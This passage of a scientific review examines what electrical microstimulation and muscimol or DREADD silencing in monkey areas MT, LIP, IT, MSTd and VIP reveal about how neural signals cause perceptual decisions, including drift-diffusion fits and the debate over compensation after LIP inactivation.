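DeAngelis and Newsome favour an explanation based on strategy. The depth of the dots changed between blocks of trials, and columns without disparity tuning respond well at every depth, so a monkey that relied on them never had to switch columns. The third monkey may have switched to whichever columns suited the current depth. That would have given it more neurons to use, which is consistent with its lower threshold of 16.1% coherence, compared with 21.5% and 22.8% for the other two. Three animals are too few to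 establish the link. Wiring could also explain the results, but it would have to differ between the third monkey and the other two.

Some disparity-tuned sites did affect direction judgements, and their effect could depend strongly on the depth of the dots. At one site, the current was equivalent to 17% coherence when the dots were at the preferred depth. The effect disappeared when the experimenters moved the dots nearer and returned to 17% when they moved them back. The trend across sites was real but weak (correlation 0.37).

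### Useful signals that the monkey did not use

Recording and stimulation conflict even more directly in studies of depth judgements. Uka and DeAngelis (2006), in *Linking neural representation to function in stereoscopic depth perception*, gave monkeys two tasks. In the coarse task, the monkey judged whether dots in visual noise were nearer or farther than the point it was looking at. In the fine task, which had no noise, it had to detect a very small difference in depth between a patch and the ring around it. Many individual MT neurons were sensitive enough to account for the monkey's performance in the fine task. Yet stimulating MT did not change judgements in that task, although stimulating the same sites biased judgements in the coarse task.

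A missed target or a weak current would have eliminated the effect of stimulation in both tasks, so this null result must come from how the monkey used MT's signals. Uka and DeAngelis traced it to the distinction between absolute and relative disparity. Absolute disparity gives an object's depth relative to the point where the eyes are looking, and relative disparity gives the difference in depth between two objects. If the patch and its ring move back together, their absolute disparities change but their relative disparity stays the same. Recordings from single MT neurons in a similar display showed that they signal absolute disparity. While the ring stays still, every change in the patch's relative disparity is also a change in its absolute disparity, so an experimenter can use such a neuron to solve the fine task. The monkey's brain apparently relies instead on neurons that signal relative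 disparity. Cicmil and Krug review another experiment that supports this, in which stimulating V4, an area where many neurons signal relative disparity, did bias fine judgements.

MT neurons also contribute to judgments that require combining motion and depth. Krug, Cicmil and colleagues (2013), in *A Causal Role for V5/MT Neurons Coding Motion-Disparity Conjunctions*, showed two monkeys a transparent rotating cylinder made of dots. The front and back surfaces move in opposite directions, so both directions and both depths are always present, and only their pairing indicates which way the cylinder turns. Stimulating a site that preferred rightward motion at a near depth increased reports of anticlockwise rotation. Stimulating another site in the same animal, which preferred rightward motion at a far depth, increased reports of clockwise rotation. Neither preferred direction nor preferred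 depth alone would have predicted both results.

Stimulation had reliable effects at 31 of the 48 sites. Relative to each monkey's threshold, the effects were about twice as large as in an earlier experiment that tested depth alone (medians of 0.42 and 0.22). Krug and colleagues suggest that they were larger because fewer neurons are tuned to the specific combination of motion and depth needed for the cylinder task, so the electrode drives a larger share of them. Choice probabilities in MT are also higher in this task than in tasks that test motion or depth alone, so the recording and stimulation results agree here. Because stimulation worked at jointly tuned sites, it is hard to argue that such neurons generally have no influence on decisions about motion.

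### Choice and reaction time in LIP

LIP neurons pose a different problem, because their activity resembles the decision itself. In *Microstimulation of macaque area LIP affects decision-making in a motion discrimination task* (2006), Hanks, Ditterich and Shadlen stimulated 24 LIP sites in two monkeys. They placed one answer light inside the region of the visual field to which the neurons responded, and the other light and the moving dots outside it. The monkeys could answer whenever they were ready, and a current of 10 to 20 microamperes stayed on from the start of the motion until their eyes moved.

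The current made the monkeys choose the light inside the response region slightly more often, an effect equivalent to adding 2.1% coherence in one monkey and 1.0% in the other. It also sped up choices of that light, by the equivalent of 4.3% and 1.7% coherence, and slowed choices of the other light, by the equivalent of 7.7% and 1.6%. The slowing was the most consistent effect, appearing at 23 of 24 sites, whereas the increase in choices of the light inside the response region appeared at 17. On interleaved trials with a single light and no motion to judge, the current changed reaction times by only about one millisecond, which is within measurement error, so it had not simply sped up or slowed down eye movements.

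A choice bias on its own could arise in several ways. The current might act like additional motion evidence, draw attention to one light, or give one eye movement a head start. Reaction times help to separate these possibilities. Hanks and colleagues used a model in which noisy evidence accumulates until it reaches one of two bounds:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + kC + \text{noise}, \qquad \text{choose when } x \geq A \text{ or } x \leq -A$$

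Here $x$ is the running total, $C$ is the signed coherence, and $k$ converts coherence into evidence per time step. Stimulation could add to the evidence at every step, in which case its effect builds up over time. Or it could add a fixed offset $z$ to the total, which moves it closer to one bound from the start. When there is no net motion, the offset makes the probability of choosing the favoured light

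$$P = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{z}{2A}$$

The best fit for the first monkey put $z$ at 16.9% of $A$, which gives a probability of 58%. With its fitted values for $k$ and $A$, adding about 2.3% coherence would produce the same bias. An experiment that measured only choices could not tell the two mechanisms apart, but they predict different reaction times. With added evidence, the model takes equally long on average to reach either bound on these trials, and both choices become about 1% quicker. With the offset, it takes about 12% less time to reach the bound for the favoured light and 10% more to reach the other.

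The same monkey had also taken part in an MT experiment, which Ditterich, Mazurek and Shadlen (2003) describe in *Microstimulation of visual cortex affects the speed of perceptual decisions*. So Hanks and colleagues could fit the model to stimulation of both areas in one animal.

| Measure in this monkey | MT stimulation | LIP stimulation |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in choices favoured by the stimulated neurons | 13.1% | 3.5% |
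| Estimated evidence added at each step, as coherence | 9.3% | 0.5% |
| Estimated offset, as a share of the distance to the bound | −1.2% | 16.9% |

Neither the evidence added by LIP stimulation nor the offset from MT stimulation could be distinguished from zero. This fits a simple account in which MT supplies momentary evidence and LIP carries the running total. The account also explains why LIP stimulation affected choice less, even though LIP is closer to the stage that produces the eye movement.

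The fit does not show that LIP does the adding. Any steady push towards one of the lights would be expected to produce an offset, including a shift of attention or a bias in a later area that receives LIP's signals. And if the stimulated neurons were summing their inputs, the effect of a current that lasts throughout the decision might be expected to build up, as it does in MT. Hanks and colleagues conclude that LIP is part of the causal chain, but acknowledge that some of the effect could come from other areas activated by the current through their connections to LIP.

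### Face-selective areas

Inferotemporal cortex (IT), in the lower part of the temporal lobe, contains clusters of neurons that respond much more to faces than to other objects. Afraz and colleagues trained monkeys to sort images into faces and non-faces. According to Cicmil and Krug, stimulating face-selective sites strongly biased the monkeys towards answering "face", and the bias was larger at more selective sites. This is the effect we would expect from the neurons' preferences. But the monkeys had only two possible answers, so they could not report whether they saw a face or an image that had changed in some other way.

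*The effect of face patch microstimulation on perception of faces and objects* (Moeller, Crapse et al., 2017) tested a wider range of images. Stimulating face-selective patches in monkeys strongly distorted their perception of faces but did not affect their perception of many other objects. It did alter their perception of some objects that share a face's general shape, such as apples, and of some abstract images that look slightly like faces, such as cartoon houses. A few of the affected objects did not normally activate the stimulated patch at all, so the patch's natural activity can have contributed little to how the monkeys perceived them.

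Surgeons sometimes place electrodes on the surface of the brain to locate the source of epileptic seizures, and some patients agree to take part in experiments during this time, in which they can say what they see. Parvizi, Jacques and colleagues (2012), in *Electrical stimulation of human fusiform face-selective regions distorts face perception*, stimulated two face-selective sites in one such patient. The faces of people in the room appeared to change shape, while objects looked normal. In *Facephenes and rainbows* (2017), Schalk, Kapeller and colleagues report that stimulation made another patient see an illusory face whatever object he was looking at, while the object itself looked unchanged.

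The second case is especially relevant to decoding because researchers can decode some information about objects other than faces from brain scans of face-selective regions. If perception of those objects depended on that information, stimulating the region might distort them. In this patient, stimulation only added a face. A single patient and a crude stimulus cannot rule out a subtler contribution, but the result is a good reason to doubt that everything decodable from a region affects what a person sees.

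Other patients' reports vary. Cicmil and Krug describe one study in which stimulation at about two thirds of face-selective sites caused face-related hallucinations or briefly stopped patients from naming familiar faces. In another, stimulating the face area produced either nothing or a simple spot of light. Differences between patients may explain this, but the pulse rates also varied across studies. Those that evoked complex images generally used about 50 pulses a second, while more recent ones that evoked only simple spots used 200. Electrodes on the brain's surface also need currents of several milliamperes, around a hundred times the current Afraz and colleagues used inside IT, so it is hard to know which neurons they excite.

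### What the current excites

In *Direct activation of sparse, distributed populations of cortical neurons by electrical microstimulation*, Histed, Bonin and Reid (2009) used a microscope to record many neurons at once while stimulating the cortex through a fine electrode. Weak currents activated a sparse scatter of cells, some of them millimetres away, while many cells closer to the tip stayed silent. Early measurements had suggested that 10 microamperes directly excites neurons within about 85 micrometres of the tip, and 20 microamperes those within 100 to 150. The scatter probably arises because the current mainly excites axons, the long fibres that carry spikes, within a few tens of micrometres of the tip, and the cell bodies of those axons may be far away.

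A spike that starts partway along an axon travels forwards to the neurons that the cell normally contacts, and backwards to the cell body, from which it can pass down the axon's other branches. Stimulating LIP can therefore activate neurons in another area that sends axons to LIP, along with that area's other targets. In the linear model, all these neurons contribute to the shift in the animal's estimate, each according to its readout weight. The experimenter usually records only a few neurons near the electrode tip, and those could all have weights of zero while more distant neurons produce the whole effect.

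A bias that matches the local neurons' preferences may still arise elsewhere, because neurons with similar preferences tend to connect to each other. In primary visual cortex, for instance, separated columns that prefer the same orientation are connected. Newsome and colleagues recognised that their current might similarly activate a wider circuit for one direction of motion. The opposite effects at sites 250 micrometres apart show that the activated circuit had a specific preference, but not which of its neurons the decision depended on.

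Stronger currents lose even this specificity. At 80 microamperes, MT stimulation no longer biased choices towards the preferred direction and worsened performance overall. Fetsch and colleagues saw a similar loss of sensitivity at 75 microamperes, and their monkeys took the safe option more often, as expected if the current excited neurons with many preferred directions. A failure to bias choices at high current is therefore weak evidence about whether the neurons normally contribute. Experimenters can avoid part of the problem by using light to excite chosen cells.

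### Influence and normal use

Even if the current excited only the intended neurons, a shift in choices would show that those neurons can influence behaviour, but not how much the animal normally relies on them. The shift depends on the readout weights and on how much firing the current adds, whereas the neurons' normal contribution depends on the same weights and on how the neurons respond to the stimulus.

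Training can also lead an animal to use neural activity that it did not use before. Cicmil and Krug review experiments in which monkeys learned to report whether a current was on, with no visual stimulus to judge. Untrained monkeys readily detected strong stimulation of primary visual cortex (V1), but they needed thousands of trials to reliably detect weak currents there or stimulation of visual areas further along. Trained monkeys could detect around 6 microamperes in V1 and 11 in IT, and they succeeded in every visual area tested. These results show that the brain can learn to use artificial activity almost anywhere in visual cortex, but they don't show that it uses each of these areas for a given natural task.

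As monkeys became better at detecting a current at one site in V1, they became worse at seeing real stimuli in the matching part of the visual field. Retraining them on the real stimuli restored their vision and made the current harder to detect again. These results are evidence against lasting damage from the electrode, and they suggest that the weights measured with stimulation can change with what the animal has practised.

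The MT experiments are less open to this objection than most. The monkeys had been rewarded only for judging motion, the experimenters usually moved to a new site each day, and the current was too weak for an untrained animal to detect reliably, so the current probably entered a route already in use for judging motion. In the LIP experiments, the monkeys had the same incentive to ignore the current, but a bias equivalent to 1% or 2% coherence doesn't show how much worse they would do without LIP.

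## Silencing the parietal area whose activity tracks decisions

Silencing LIP is the direct way to find out how much a monkey needs it. Results since 2016 range from no detectable effect on motion judgements to a strong bias. Part of the disagreement is about what a failure to find an effect would mean.

### Why ramping activity looked like accumulating evidence

An LIP neuron fires when a target appears in one region of the visual field, its response field, and when the monkey plans a saccade to that region. Experimenters usually put one of the two answer lights in the response field and keep the moving dots out of it. The neuron's average firing rate then ramps up for motion towards that light and down for motion towards the other, and it changes faster when the motion is stronger. If the monkey can answer whenever it is ready, the rate reaches roughly the same level just before each saccade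 to the light in the response field, however strong the motion was.

The running total $x$ in Hanks and colleagues' model also has an average slope that depends on coherence, and it always finishes at the same bound. MT's steady firing has neither property, so many neuroscientists concluded that LIP adds up the evidence from MT, or at least holds the result.

Average firing rates could not establish this, because averaging over trials cancels the noise in $x$ and leaves only the drift. If a neuron's rate jumped from low to high at a different moment on each trial, the average would still be a ramp, and a steeper one if strong motion made the jumps come sooner. Steinemann, Stine and colleagues (2023), in *Direct observation of the neural computations underlying a single decision*, largely solved this problem by recording many LIP neurons at once and following their joint activity within single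 trials. This activity fluctuated much as the model's noisy total should, and it predicted the choice and reaction time on the same trial. Stine, Trautmann and colleagues (2023), in *A neural mechanism for terminating decisions*, found that a 100-millisecond pulse of extra motion altered LIP activity for several hundred milliseconds, as expected if the activity reflects everything added so far.

An area could also track the total accurately because another area computes it and passes it on. Pisupati, Chartarifsky and Churchland (2016) raise this question in the title of their commentary on the first silencing study below, *Decision Activity in Parietal Cortex: Leader or Follower?*

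### Muscimol in MT and in LIP

In *Dissociated functional significance of decision-related activity in the primate dorsal stream*, Katz, Yates and colleagues (2016) recorded from both areas and then silenced them in the same two monkeys. The display was a grid of 19 small striped patches, some of which drifted together while the rest flickered. As in the later experiment by Levi and colleagues, the motion came in seven 150-millisecond pulses, and the monkey reported the net direction.

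The average choice probability was 0.54 across 90 MT neurons and 0.70 across 96 LIP neurons, but these figures come from different time windows. The researchers counted MT spikes during the motion. For LIP, according to their methods section, they used a 400-millisecond window ending shortly before the saccade (a figure legend puts it during the motion). At least half of the window before the saccade fell after the motion ended, when the monkey was waiting to look at a light it had probably already chosen. Any area involved in planning the saccade should have a high choice probability at that point.

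Katz and colleagues silenced neurons by infusing muscimol where they had found the most typical MT or LIP neurons. In every session, electrodes at least a millimetre from the infusion tube showed that neurons stopped firing. The team estimated that the drug silenced a sphere about 2.5 millimetres in radius.

In MT, muscimol cut sensitivity by 68.5% over six sessions. In three of them, the researchers also showed the motion outside the silenced part of the visual field, and performance returned to normal, so the drug had not simply made the monkeys drowsy or careless.

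Across 21 LIP sessions with one answer light in the silenced field, sensitivity fell by 3.7%, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The midpoint of the psychometric curve hardly moved. The reported statistics imply a 95% confidence interval from roughly a 9% loss of sensitivity to a 2% gain, which rules out a loss close to the one in MT under these conditions. The monkeys also did not start to rely more on early or late pulses, which they might have done if silencing LIP had made their memory for evidence leak.

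The drug did change behaviour in another task. Two targets flashed for a fifth of a second, and after a delay the monkey could look at the remembered location of either, with no wrong answer. Over 34 sessions, silencing LIP reduced choices of the target on the side opposite the silenced hemisphere by 8.9% on average. In one session, they fell from 56% to 31%. Saccades to that side also landed about a third of a degree further from their target. Sessions with larger effects on free choices did not tend to have larger effects on motion judgements.

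Katz and colleagues also looked for signs that other areas were compensating. Running averages over 40 trials showed no early deficit that later recovered. In 13 of the 21 sessions, the monkeys worked on the motion task during the drug infusion, and their accuracy and bias did not change systematically during that time. There was also no effect in early sessions that disappeared in later ones. To limit help from LIP in the other hemisphere, the researchers ran six more sessions with both answer lights on the affected side, and again found no clear change. They also found none in two sessions with ordinary random dots.

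They concluded that LIP's decision signals do not seem critical for judging motion, and noted a similar result in the posterior parietal cortex of rats. They left open the possibility that LIP normally contributes to these judgments alongside other areas that can make them without it.

### Motion in the silenced field

The motion in these LIP experiments lay outside the silenced field, and Katz and colleagues suggested placing it inside. Yang Zhou and David Freedman did so in *Posterior parietal cortex plays a causal role in perceptual and categorical decisions* (2019). UChicago Medicine's *Area of brain associated with spatial awareness and planning actions also plays crucial role* gives an example of the task, in which the monkeys looked at a green spot if dots moved up and to the left and at a red spot if they moved the opposite way. The monkeys' decisions got worse while the drug silenced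 LIP and recovered once it wore off. Afterwards, the researchers recorded from the same pool of neurons and found that activity there correlated strongly with the kind of decisions the drug had impaired.

According to the paper's abstract, as reprinted by Neuroscience News, silencing affected both how the monkeys evaluated the stimulus and how they chose where to look, but it impaired decisions more when the stimulus was in the silenced field than when the answer targets were. Freedman explains the 2016 result by arguing that Katz and colleagues tested LIP's role in planning the eye movement, whereas LIP contributes more to interpreting what the monkey sees.

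This is good evidence that LIP affects visual decisions, but it doesn't establish the original interpretation of the ramp. Researchers had found the ramp with an answer light in the response field and the motion elsewhere, and Zhou and Freedman saw the weaker effect in that arrangement. A monkey that judges motion badly in the silenced field might have trouble attending to that part of the screen, or seeing the motion there clearly, rather than trouble adding up evidence.

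*Anatomical circuits for flexible spatial mapping by single neurons in posterior parietal cortex* offers one reason why the screen layout might matter so much. It describes LIP neurons that respond to stimuli in one place and to planned saccades to a different place. Which neurons take part in a decision would then depend on where the experimenter puts the dots and the lights. These neurons are particularly common in the lower part of LIP, the main target of Katz and colleagues' infusions. Nobody has yet silenced them selectively, so they are a plausible but undemonstrated cause of the conflicting results.

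Chen and colleagues (2020) cooled parietal cortex in monkeys to study salience, the degree to which an object stands out from its surroundings. Cooling weakened salience signals in prefrontal cortex, and salient objects had less influence on where the monkeys looked. The monkeys also became strongly biased against targets on the affected side. This bias was larger than those that followed muscimol injections, possibly because cooling usually silences a larger area. But the cooled area included other parietal areas besides LIP, so the bias can't be attributed to LIP alone.

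### A bias that fades within a session

In *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation are compensated at two time scales*, Jeurissen, Shushruth and colleagues (2022) suspected that earlier injections had missed many of the relevant neurons and that other areas had made up for the loss. They first mapped the LIP neurons that stay active while a monkey plans a saccade. These neurons extended 6 to 10 millimetres from front to back and 3 to 7 millimetres from top to bottom, more than a sphere 2.5 millimetres in radius can cover.

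They then silenced the mapped region in one hemisphere in each of four monkeys. Three received muscimol at four depths along a single track. The fourth had neurons carrying an inhibitory DREADD, which the researchers activated with the drug clozapine. By their estimate, they silenced about 1.5 times as much cortex as Katz and colleagues or Zhou and Freedman did.

Two monkeys judged whether random dots moved left or right, with the dots on the unaffected side of the screen. The other two saw a light appear on each side, up to 240 milliseconds apart, then looked at the remembered location of the first one. In the first 100 trials after silencing, all four were biased against the affected side. When that side was the correct answer, they chose correctly on about 60% of trials, compared with 80% to 100% when the other side was correct. The bias was larger in the task with two lights, but one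 of those lights was on the affected side, so the monkeys may have been slower to notice it. The dots task is therefore a cleaner test of whether silencing affects the decision.

The bias faded over a few hundred trials and was nearly gone by trial 500. This decline was highly reliable in three monkeys and borderline in the fourth. The bias also weakened from one session to the next in all three monkeys that received muscimol, although recordings showed that the drug still silenced neurons throughout every session. In the monkey with the DREADD, the bias depended strongly on the dose of clozapine, and changes in dose may have hidden any trend across sessions.

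Two features of the study probably exaggerate the fading. To follow the bias within a session, the researchers kept only sessions in which it was statistically significant in the first 100 trials. Chance will have inflated the early bias in some of these sessions, making the later recovery look larger than it was. One monkey also received 45 microlitres of muscimol in its first session instead of the usual 20, so some of its improvement after that session could reflect the smaller dose. Neither explains why a large bias nearly disappeared, or why the bias declined across sessions in the other two monkeys.

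### Does compensation explain the earlier null result?

Jeurissen and colleagues write that their findings "readily explain" the discrepancy with Katz and colleagues. They explain part of it. The two experiments differed in several ways at once:

| | Katz and colleagues | Jeurissen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Monkeys | 2 | 4 |
| Muscimol per session | 5–12 microlitres, 56 micrograms on average | Usually 20 microlitres, 160 micrograms |
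| During the infusion | Monkeys did the motion task in 13 of 21 sessions | Monkeys watched cartoons |
| Main comparison | Whole sessions, usually a day apart | 100 trials before and after silencing |
| Sensitivity | 3.7% lower, not reliable | Inconsistent across monkeys |
| Bias | None detected | Strong at first, then fading |

The larger dose matters less than it may seem to, because silencing 1.5 times the volume extends the radius of a sphere by only 14%, from 2.5 to about 2.9 millimetres. The real shape was probably longer than a sphere, because the drug was injected at four depths. Jeurissen and colleagues used only 8 microlitres in one session, close to Katz and colleagues' average of 7.4, and behaviour did not change. That fits Jeurissen and colleagues' explanation, but it was a single session, and the monkey could have learned to manage without LIP in the three sessions before it.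 The link between clozapine dose and bias in the fourth monkey is better evidence that the degree of silencing matters. Katz and colleagues found no such link across muscimol doses of 40 to 80 micrograms, but all of these are below the dose that worked in the other laboratory.

As for timing, suppose the bias decays exponentially from an initial value $b_0$, with a time constant of $\tau$ trials. Its average over a session of $N$ trials is

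$$\bar{b} = b_0\,\frac{\tau}{N}\left(1 - e^{-N/\tau}\right)$$

With a $\tau$ of 150, about 4% of the bias remains after 500 trials, which is roughly what Jeurissen and colleagues observed. Katz and colleagues' sessions had a median length of 409 trials. Over that many trials, the bias would still average 34% of its initial size, and the earliest of their 40-trial running averages should have shown most of the initial bias. Compensation at that speed therefore cannot explain their result by itself. With a $\tau$ of 20, the average drops to 5%, and much of the bias would be gone within the 10 to 30 warm-up trials they excluded from the analysis. Compensation could have been that fast if less of LIP was silent to begin with. It could also have started before the main measurements, because the monkeys were often doing the task while the drug took hold, whereas Jeurissen and colleagues' monkeys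 had no such practice until their neurons were silent.

Jeurissen and colleagues also suggest that the conspicuous drifting patches in Katz and colleagues' display may have discouraged the monkeys from combining evidence over time. This seems less likely. Silencing MT reduced the influence of all seven pulses about evenly, which implies that the monkeys were using the whole sequence. Silencing the parietal area also had no effect with ordinary dots, though this was tested in only two sessions.

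The two laboratories' results are more alike than their conclusions. At the end of each session, Jeurissen and colleagues offered two of their monkeys a piece of fruit on each side of the mouth. Both monkeys still strongly preferred the fruit on the unaffected side, even though their bias in the trained task had faded. Similarly, Katz and colleagues' monkeys were biased in their free choices but not in their motion judgements.

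### Bias and sensitivity

The fading bias shows that LIP can affect decisions, but sensitivity is usually more informative about whether LIP accumulates the evidence for them. Jeurissen and colleagues fitted a psychometric curve in which the log-odds of choosing the affected side are $\beta_0 + \beta_1 s$, where $s$ is the strength of the evidence for that side, $\beta_1$ is the sensitivity and $\beta_0$ is the bias. Silencing mainly made $\beta_0$ negative. The researchers compare this to the effect of telling the animal that one answer is less likely or less valuable.

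Suppose a monkey sees motion of a single strength and is right 60% of the time when the correct choice is on the affected side and 90% of the time when it is on the other side. Its $\beta_0$ is about −0.9. Returning $\beta_0$ to zero without changing $\beta_1$ would make the monkey right 79% of the time on both sides. This would raise its overall accuracy by only 4 percentage points, from 75%, so an experimenter who pooled the two sides could easily overlook the deficit.

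The example also suggests a simple form of compensation. A monkey that keeps missing rewards on one side can require less evidence before choosing that side, without any other area taking over what LIP was computing. The monkeys in the MT stimulation experiments did something similar when they shifted their choices against the effect of the current to keep their answers balanced. This account would explain why the bias persisted with fruit and in Katz and colleagues' free-choice task, where either choice could earn a reward and the animal had no incentive to correct itself. Jeurissen and colleagues favour the idea that brain areas further along detect the loss and draw on other sources of information. Their experiment does not distinguish the two accounts, and they say that it doesn't address the mechanism.

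Sensitivity is harder to restore this way, because changing $\beta_0$ cannot replace missing evidence. Sensitivity fell reliably in two of the four monkeys, though in one of them only when the researchers combined several sessions. They point out that LIP in the intact hemisphere still represents the evidence for both answers, so silencing one side should mostly produce a bias even if LIP accumulates evidence. That is a fair defence, but their main result then fits both an accumulator and an area that only adds a preference for one side of space.

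In six sessions, Katz and colleagues put both lights on the affected side. These sessions come closer to separating these accounts, because LIP in the silenced hemisphere should then represent both answers. If the monkey depends on that signal, silencing LIP should reduce its sensitivity. Sensitivity did not clearly fall, though the volume of muscimol may again have been too small. Repeating this arrangement with the larger injection, and analysing the first trials of the first session separately, would be more informative than demonstrating the bias again.

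### Causation does not imply necessity

Jeurissen and colleagues draw the general lesson that "causation does not imply necessity". A brain area may normally help cause a choice even if the animal would choose just as well without it. If two people carry a table that either could carry alone, both are holding it up, and it does not fall when one lets go. Silencing LIP tests what happens without it, whereas the question is how the brain divides the work when nothing has been silenced.

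Silencing an area that contributes to decisions can leave performance unchanged even if nothing in the brain adapts. In the earlier example, where the brain averages estimates from two areas, silencing the noisier one had no effect on performance even though its estimate got half the weight. Adaptation can also hide an area's causal role, and it can happen quickly. Wilke, Kagan and Andersen (2012), in *Functional imaging reveals rapid reorganization of cortical activity after parietal inactivation in monkeys*, scanned monkeys' brains while muscimol silenced LIP. The monkeys chose targets on the affected side less often, and when they did choose them, activity in the cortex was higher than in sessions without the drug. We would expect this extra activity if other areas were compensating for LIP, though a scan cannot show that it helped.

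But if compensation can explain away any null result, no silencing experiment could count against LIP. To be testable, the compensation account must predict a pattern such as the one Jeurissen and colleagues found, an initial deficit that shrank with practice while the neurons stayed silent. Katz and colleagues looked for the same pattern and did not find it, so their result still counts against a large and necessary role for the part of LIP that they silenced. How strongly it counts depends on how fast compensation can happen. *Focal optogenetic suppression in macaque area MT biases direction discrimination and decision confidence* (2018) reports that in MT it can happen in less than a second.

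A deficit also does not prove that the silenced neurons were doing the computation, because silencing one area can disrupt another that relies on its input. In principle, this objection applies to both Zhou and Freedman's result and the bias that Jeurissen and colleagues reported.

### Newer recordings from LIP

Much of the evidence since 2022 has come from dense recordings, which describe LIP's activity far better than before but mostly do not test its role in the decision. The most relevant perturbation was in the superior colliculus, which receives signals from LIP and sends some back. Stine and colleagues recorded from both structures in two monkeys doing the dots task. Activity in LIP drifted gradually, while the colliculus produced sudden bursts, usually just before the monkey committed to a choice. Stine and colleagues proposed that the colliculus detects when the total in LIP is high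 enough.

They then silenced part of the colliculus with muscimol. The monkeys chose the affected side less often and took an average of 0.18 seconds longer to do so. A general slowing of eye movements could explain only about 0.05 seconds of that delay. The monkeys' choices also followed the evidence more closely, as expected if they were gathering more of it before answering. In the fitted model, the bound for the affected side rose by 32%, compared with 7% after injections of salt water. Activity in LIP built up for longer and reached a higher level before the saccade.

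This makes it unlikely that LIP merely receives a copy of the finished decision from the colliculus, because silencing the colliculus should then have weakened the build-up in LIP instead of prolonging it. The result fits the idea that the colliculus receives the total from LIP, but it would look much the same if both received it from another area, such as the frontal eye field, a part of the frontal lobe with similar activity.

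In *Neuronal activity in posterior parietal cortex area LIP*, Brunamonti and Paré (2023) cued monkeys to make a saccade and on some trials signalled them to cancel it. LIP neurons fired the same way whether or not the monkey moved its eyes, so their activity cannot be the command to move. It could still help determine which movement the monkey prepares.

*Behavioral demands organize a decision process into distinct yet coordinated neural representations* (So, Zylberberg and Shadlen, September 2026) reported recordings from 3,566 LIP neurons in two monkeys. Each monkey looked at a neutral target once it had decided which way the dots had moved, and later looked at one of two other targets to give its answer. One decoder predicted the time of the first saccade and another predicted the answer. Their patterns of weights were almost entirely unrelated and relied largely on different neurons.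 From 200 to 300 milliseconds after the motion began, fluctuations in the answer signal increasingly predicted later fluctuations in the decision-time signal.

These findings support the view that LIP represents decisions as plans for particular actions. That would help explain why silencing part of it biases a monkey against some eye movements without making it worse at judging motion in general. According to So and colleagues, each of the two signals drives its own saccade, and one passes information to the other. The recordings don't establish either claim, because a third area that fed the two groups of neurons at different delays could produce the same sequence.

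Training may account for some of the remaining differences between laboratories. *Low-dimensional encoding of decisions in parietal cortex reflects long-term training history* finds that LIP activity differs between monkeys that do the same tasks after different earlier training. Monkeys need months to learn these tasks, and animals in two laboratories could come to rely on LIP to different degrees. Each silencing study used only two to four monkeys, so the effects of training cannot yet be separated from those of dose, display or timing.

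## Heading perception: the better predictor was the less needed area

Studies of heading perception allow a closer comparison of recording and silencing than the LIP studies do. Collaborating researchers recorded from the brain areas MSTd and VIP and silenced each with nearly the same injections, using the same task. VIP neurons predicted the monkeys' choices better than MSTd neurons did, but only silencing MSTd made the monkeys worse at judging their heading.

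### Judging the direction of travel

A monkey moving forwards can judge its heading from vestibular signals and from optic flow, the outward streaming of the scene from the point it is heading towards. Gu, DeAngelis and Angelaki (2012) tested both in *Causal Links between Dorsal Medial Superior Temporal Area Neurons and Multisensory Heading*. Their monkeys sat on a motorised platform and kept their eyes on a spot in the middle of a screen. After each two-second movement, they looked at one of two lights to report whether their heading was left or right of straight ahead.

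On vestibular trials, the platform moved and the screen showed only the spot. On visual trials, the platform stayed still while a field of stars streamed past. Combined trials had both platform motion and moving stars. The researchers scrambled some of the stars so that each monkey found the visual and vestibular trials about equally hard. They measured each monkey's threshold, the angle from straight ahead at which it answered correctly 84% of the time. This threshold equals $\vartheta$ in the readout equations, because a monkey that gets 84% right at 2° can tell 1° left from 1° right, headings 2° apart, about 68% of the time.

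If the two cues have independent noise, the best way of combining them gives

$$\frac{1}{\vartheta_{\text{both}}^2} = \frac{1}{\vartheta_{\text{visual}}^2} + \frac{1}{\vartheta_{\text{vestibular}}^2}$$

so two thresholds of 2° should become one of 1.4°. The monkeys came close to this.

Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues reanalysed recordings of 129 MSTd neurons and 88 VIP neurons from monkeys doing this task. Individual neurons in the two areas were about equally sensitive to heading, but VIP neurons had higher choice correlations on both visual and vestibular trials. VIP also seems well suited to combining the cues, since its neurons with matching visual and vestibular preferences discriminated headings better when both cues were present, much as the monkeys do. *Functional specializations of the ventral intraparietal area for multisensory heading discrimination* (Chen, Deangelis and Angelaki,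 2013) reports this result. From the recordings alone, VIP looks at least as important as MSTd.

### Silencing the two areas

Gu and colleagues silenced MSTd with muscimol in 27 experiments on three monkeys, making four injections of about 2 microlitres each time, two in each hemisphere. Visual thresholds roughly tripled. In one experiment, the threshold rose from 2.4° to 9.0°, was still 6.2° twelve hours later, and was back to 2.0° the following day. Vestibular thresholds rose much less, by 11% straight after the injections and 19% after twelve hours, and combined thresholds rose by 36% and 44%. Salt water injections raised none of these thresholds.

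The effect depended heavily on how much tissue was silenced. A single injection had no reliable effect in four experiments, and two injections in the same hemisphere had only a modest one. From these results alone, an experimenter could have concluded that monkeys hardly need MSTd for this task.

In 2016, Aihua Chen and others published the matching experiment on VIP. According to Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, its protocol was nearly identical, but neither visual nor vestibular thresholds changed reliably in the two monkeys tested, one of which had also taken part in the MSTd experiment. If anything, vestibular thresholds were slightly lower after the injections. The VIP recordings came from other animals, so individual differences might have explained the mismatch between recording and silencing. To check this, the researchers injected muscimol in another monkey, at VIP sites where they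 had already found neurons with high choice correlations, and got similar results.

Rapid compensation may have hidden part of LIP's role, and it could have hidden VIP's role too. It would have to succeed for VIP but fail for MSTd, in the same task and on the same schedule. That is possible if MSTd can take over for VIP but not the reverse.

The MSTd results also imply that some other area contributes. Gu and colleagues simulated a single area that supplies both visual and vestibular information, and found that removing part of it raised all the thresholds in the same proportion, which is very different from what happened in the monkeys. The simulation matched the monkeys' behaviour much better when it included a second area, dominated by vestibular signals, that the injections did not reach. Candidates for this area include the visual posterior sylvian area (VPS) and the parietoinsular vestibular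 cortex. Silencing the latter does impair heading judgements, according to the review *Vestibular System and Self-Motion*.

### Separating heading from choice

VIP's strong choice signals could be feedback from the decision. Zaidel, DeAngelis and Angelaki (2017), in *Decoupled choice-driven and stimulus-related activity in parietal neurons may be misrepresented*, looked for signs of this in 307 VIP and 182 MSTd neurons from two monkeys, along with several hundred neurons from earlier studies. They fitted each neuron's firing rate with

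$$\text{rate} = k_0 + k_h \times \text{heading} + k_c \times \text{choice}$$

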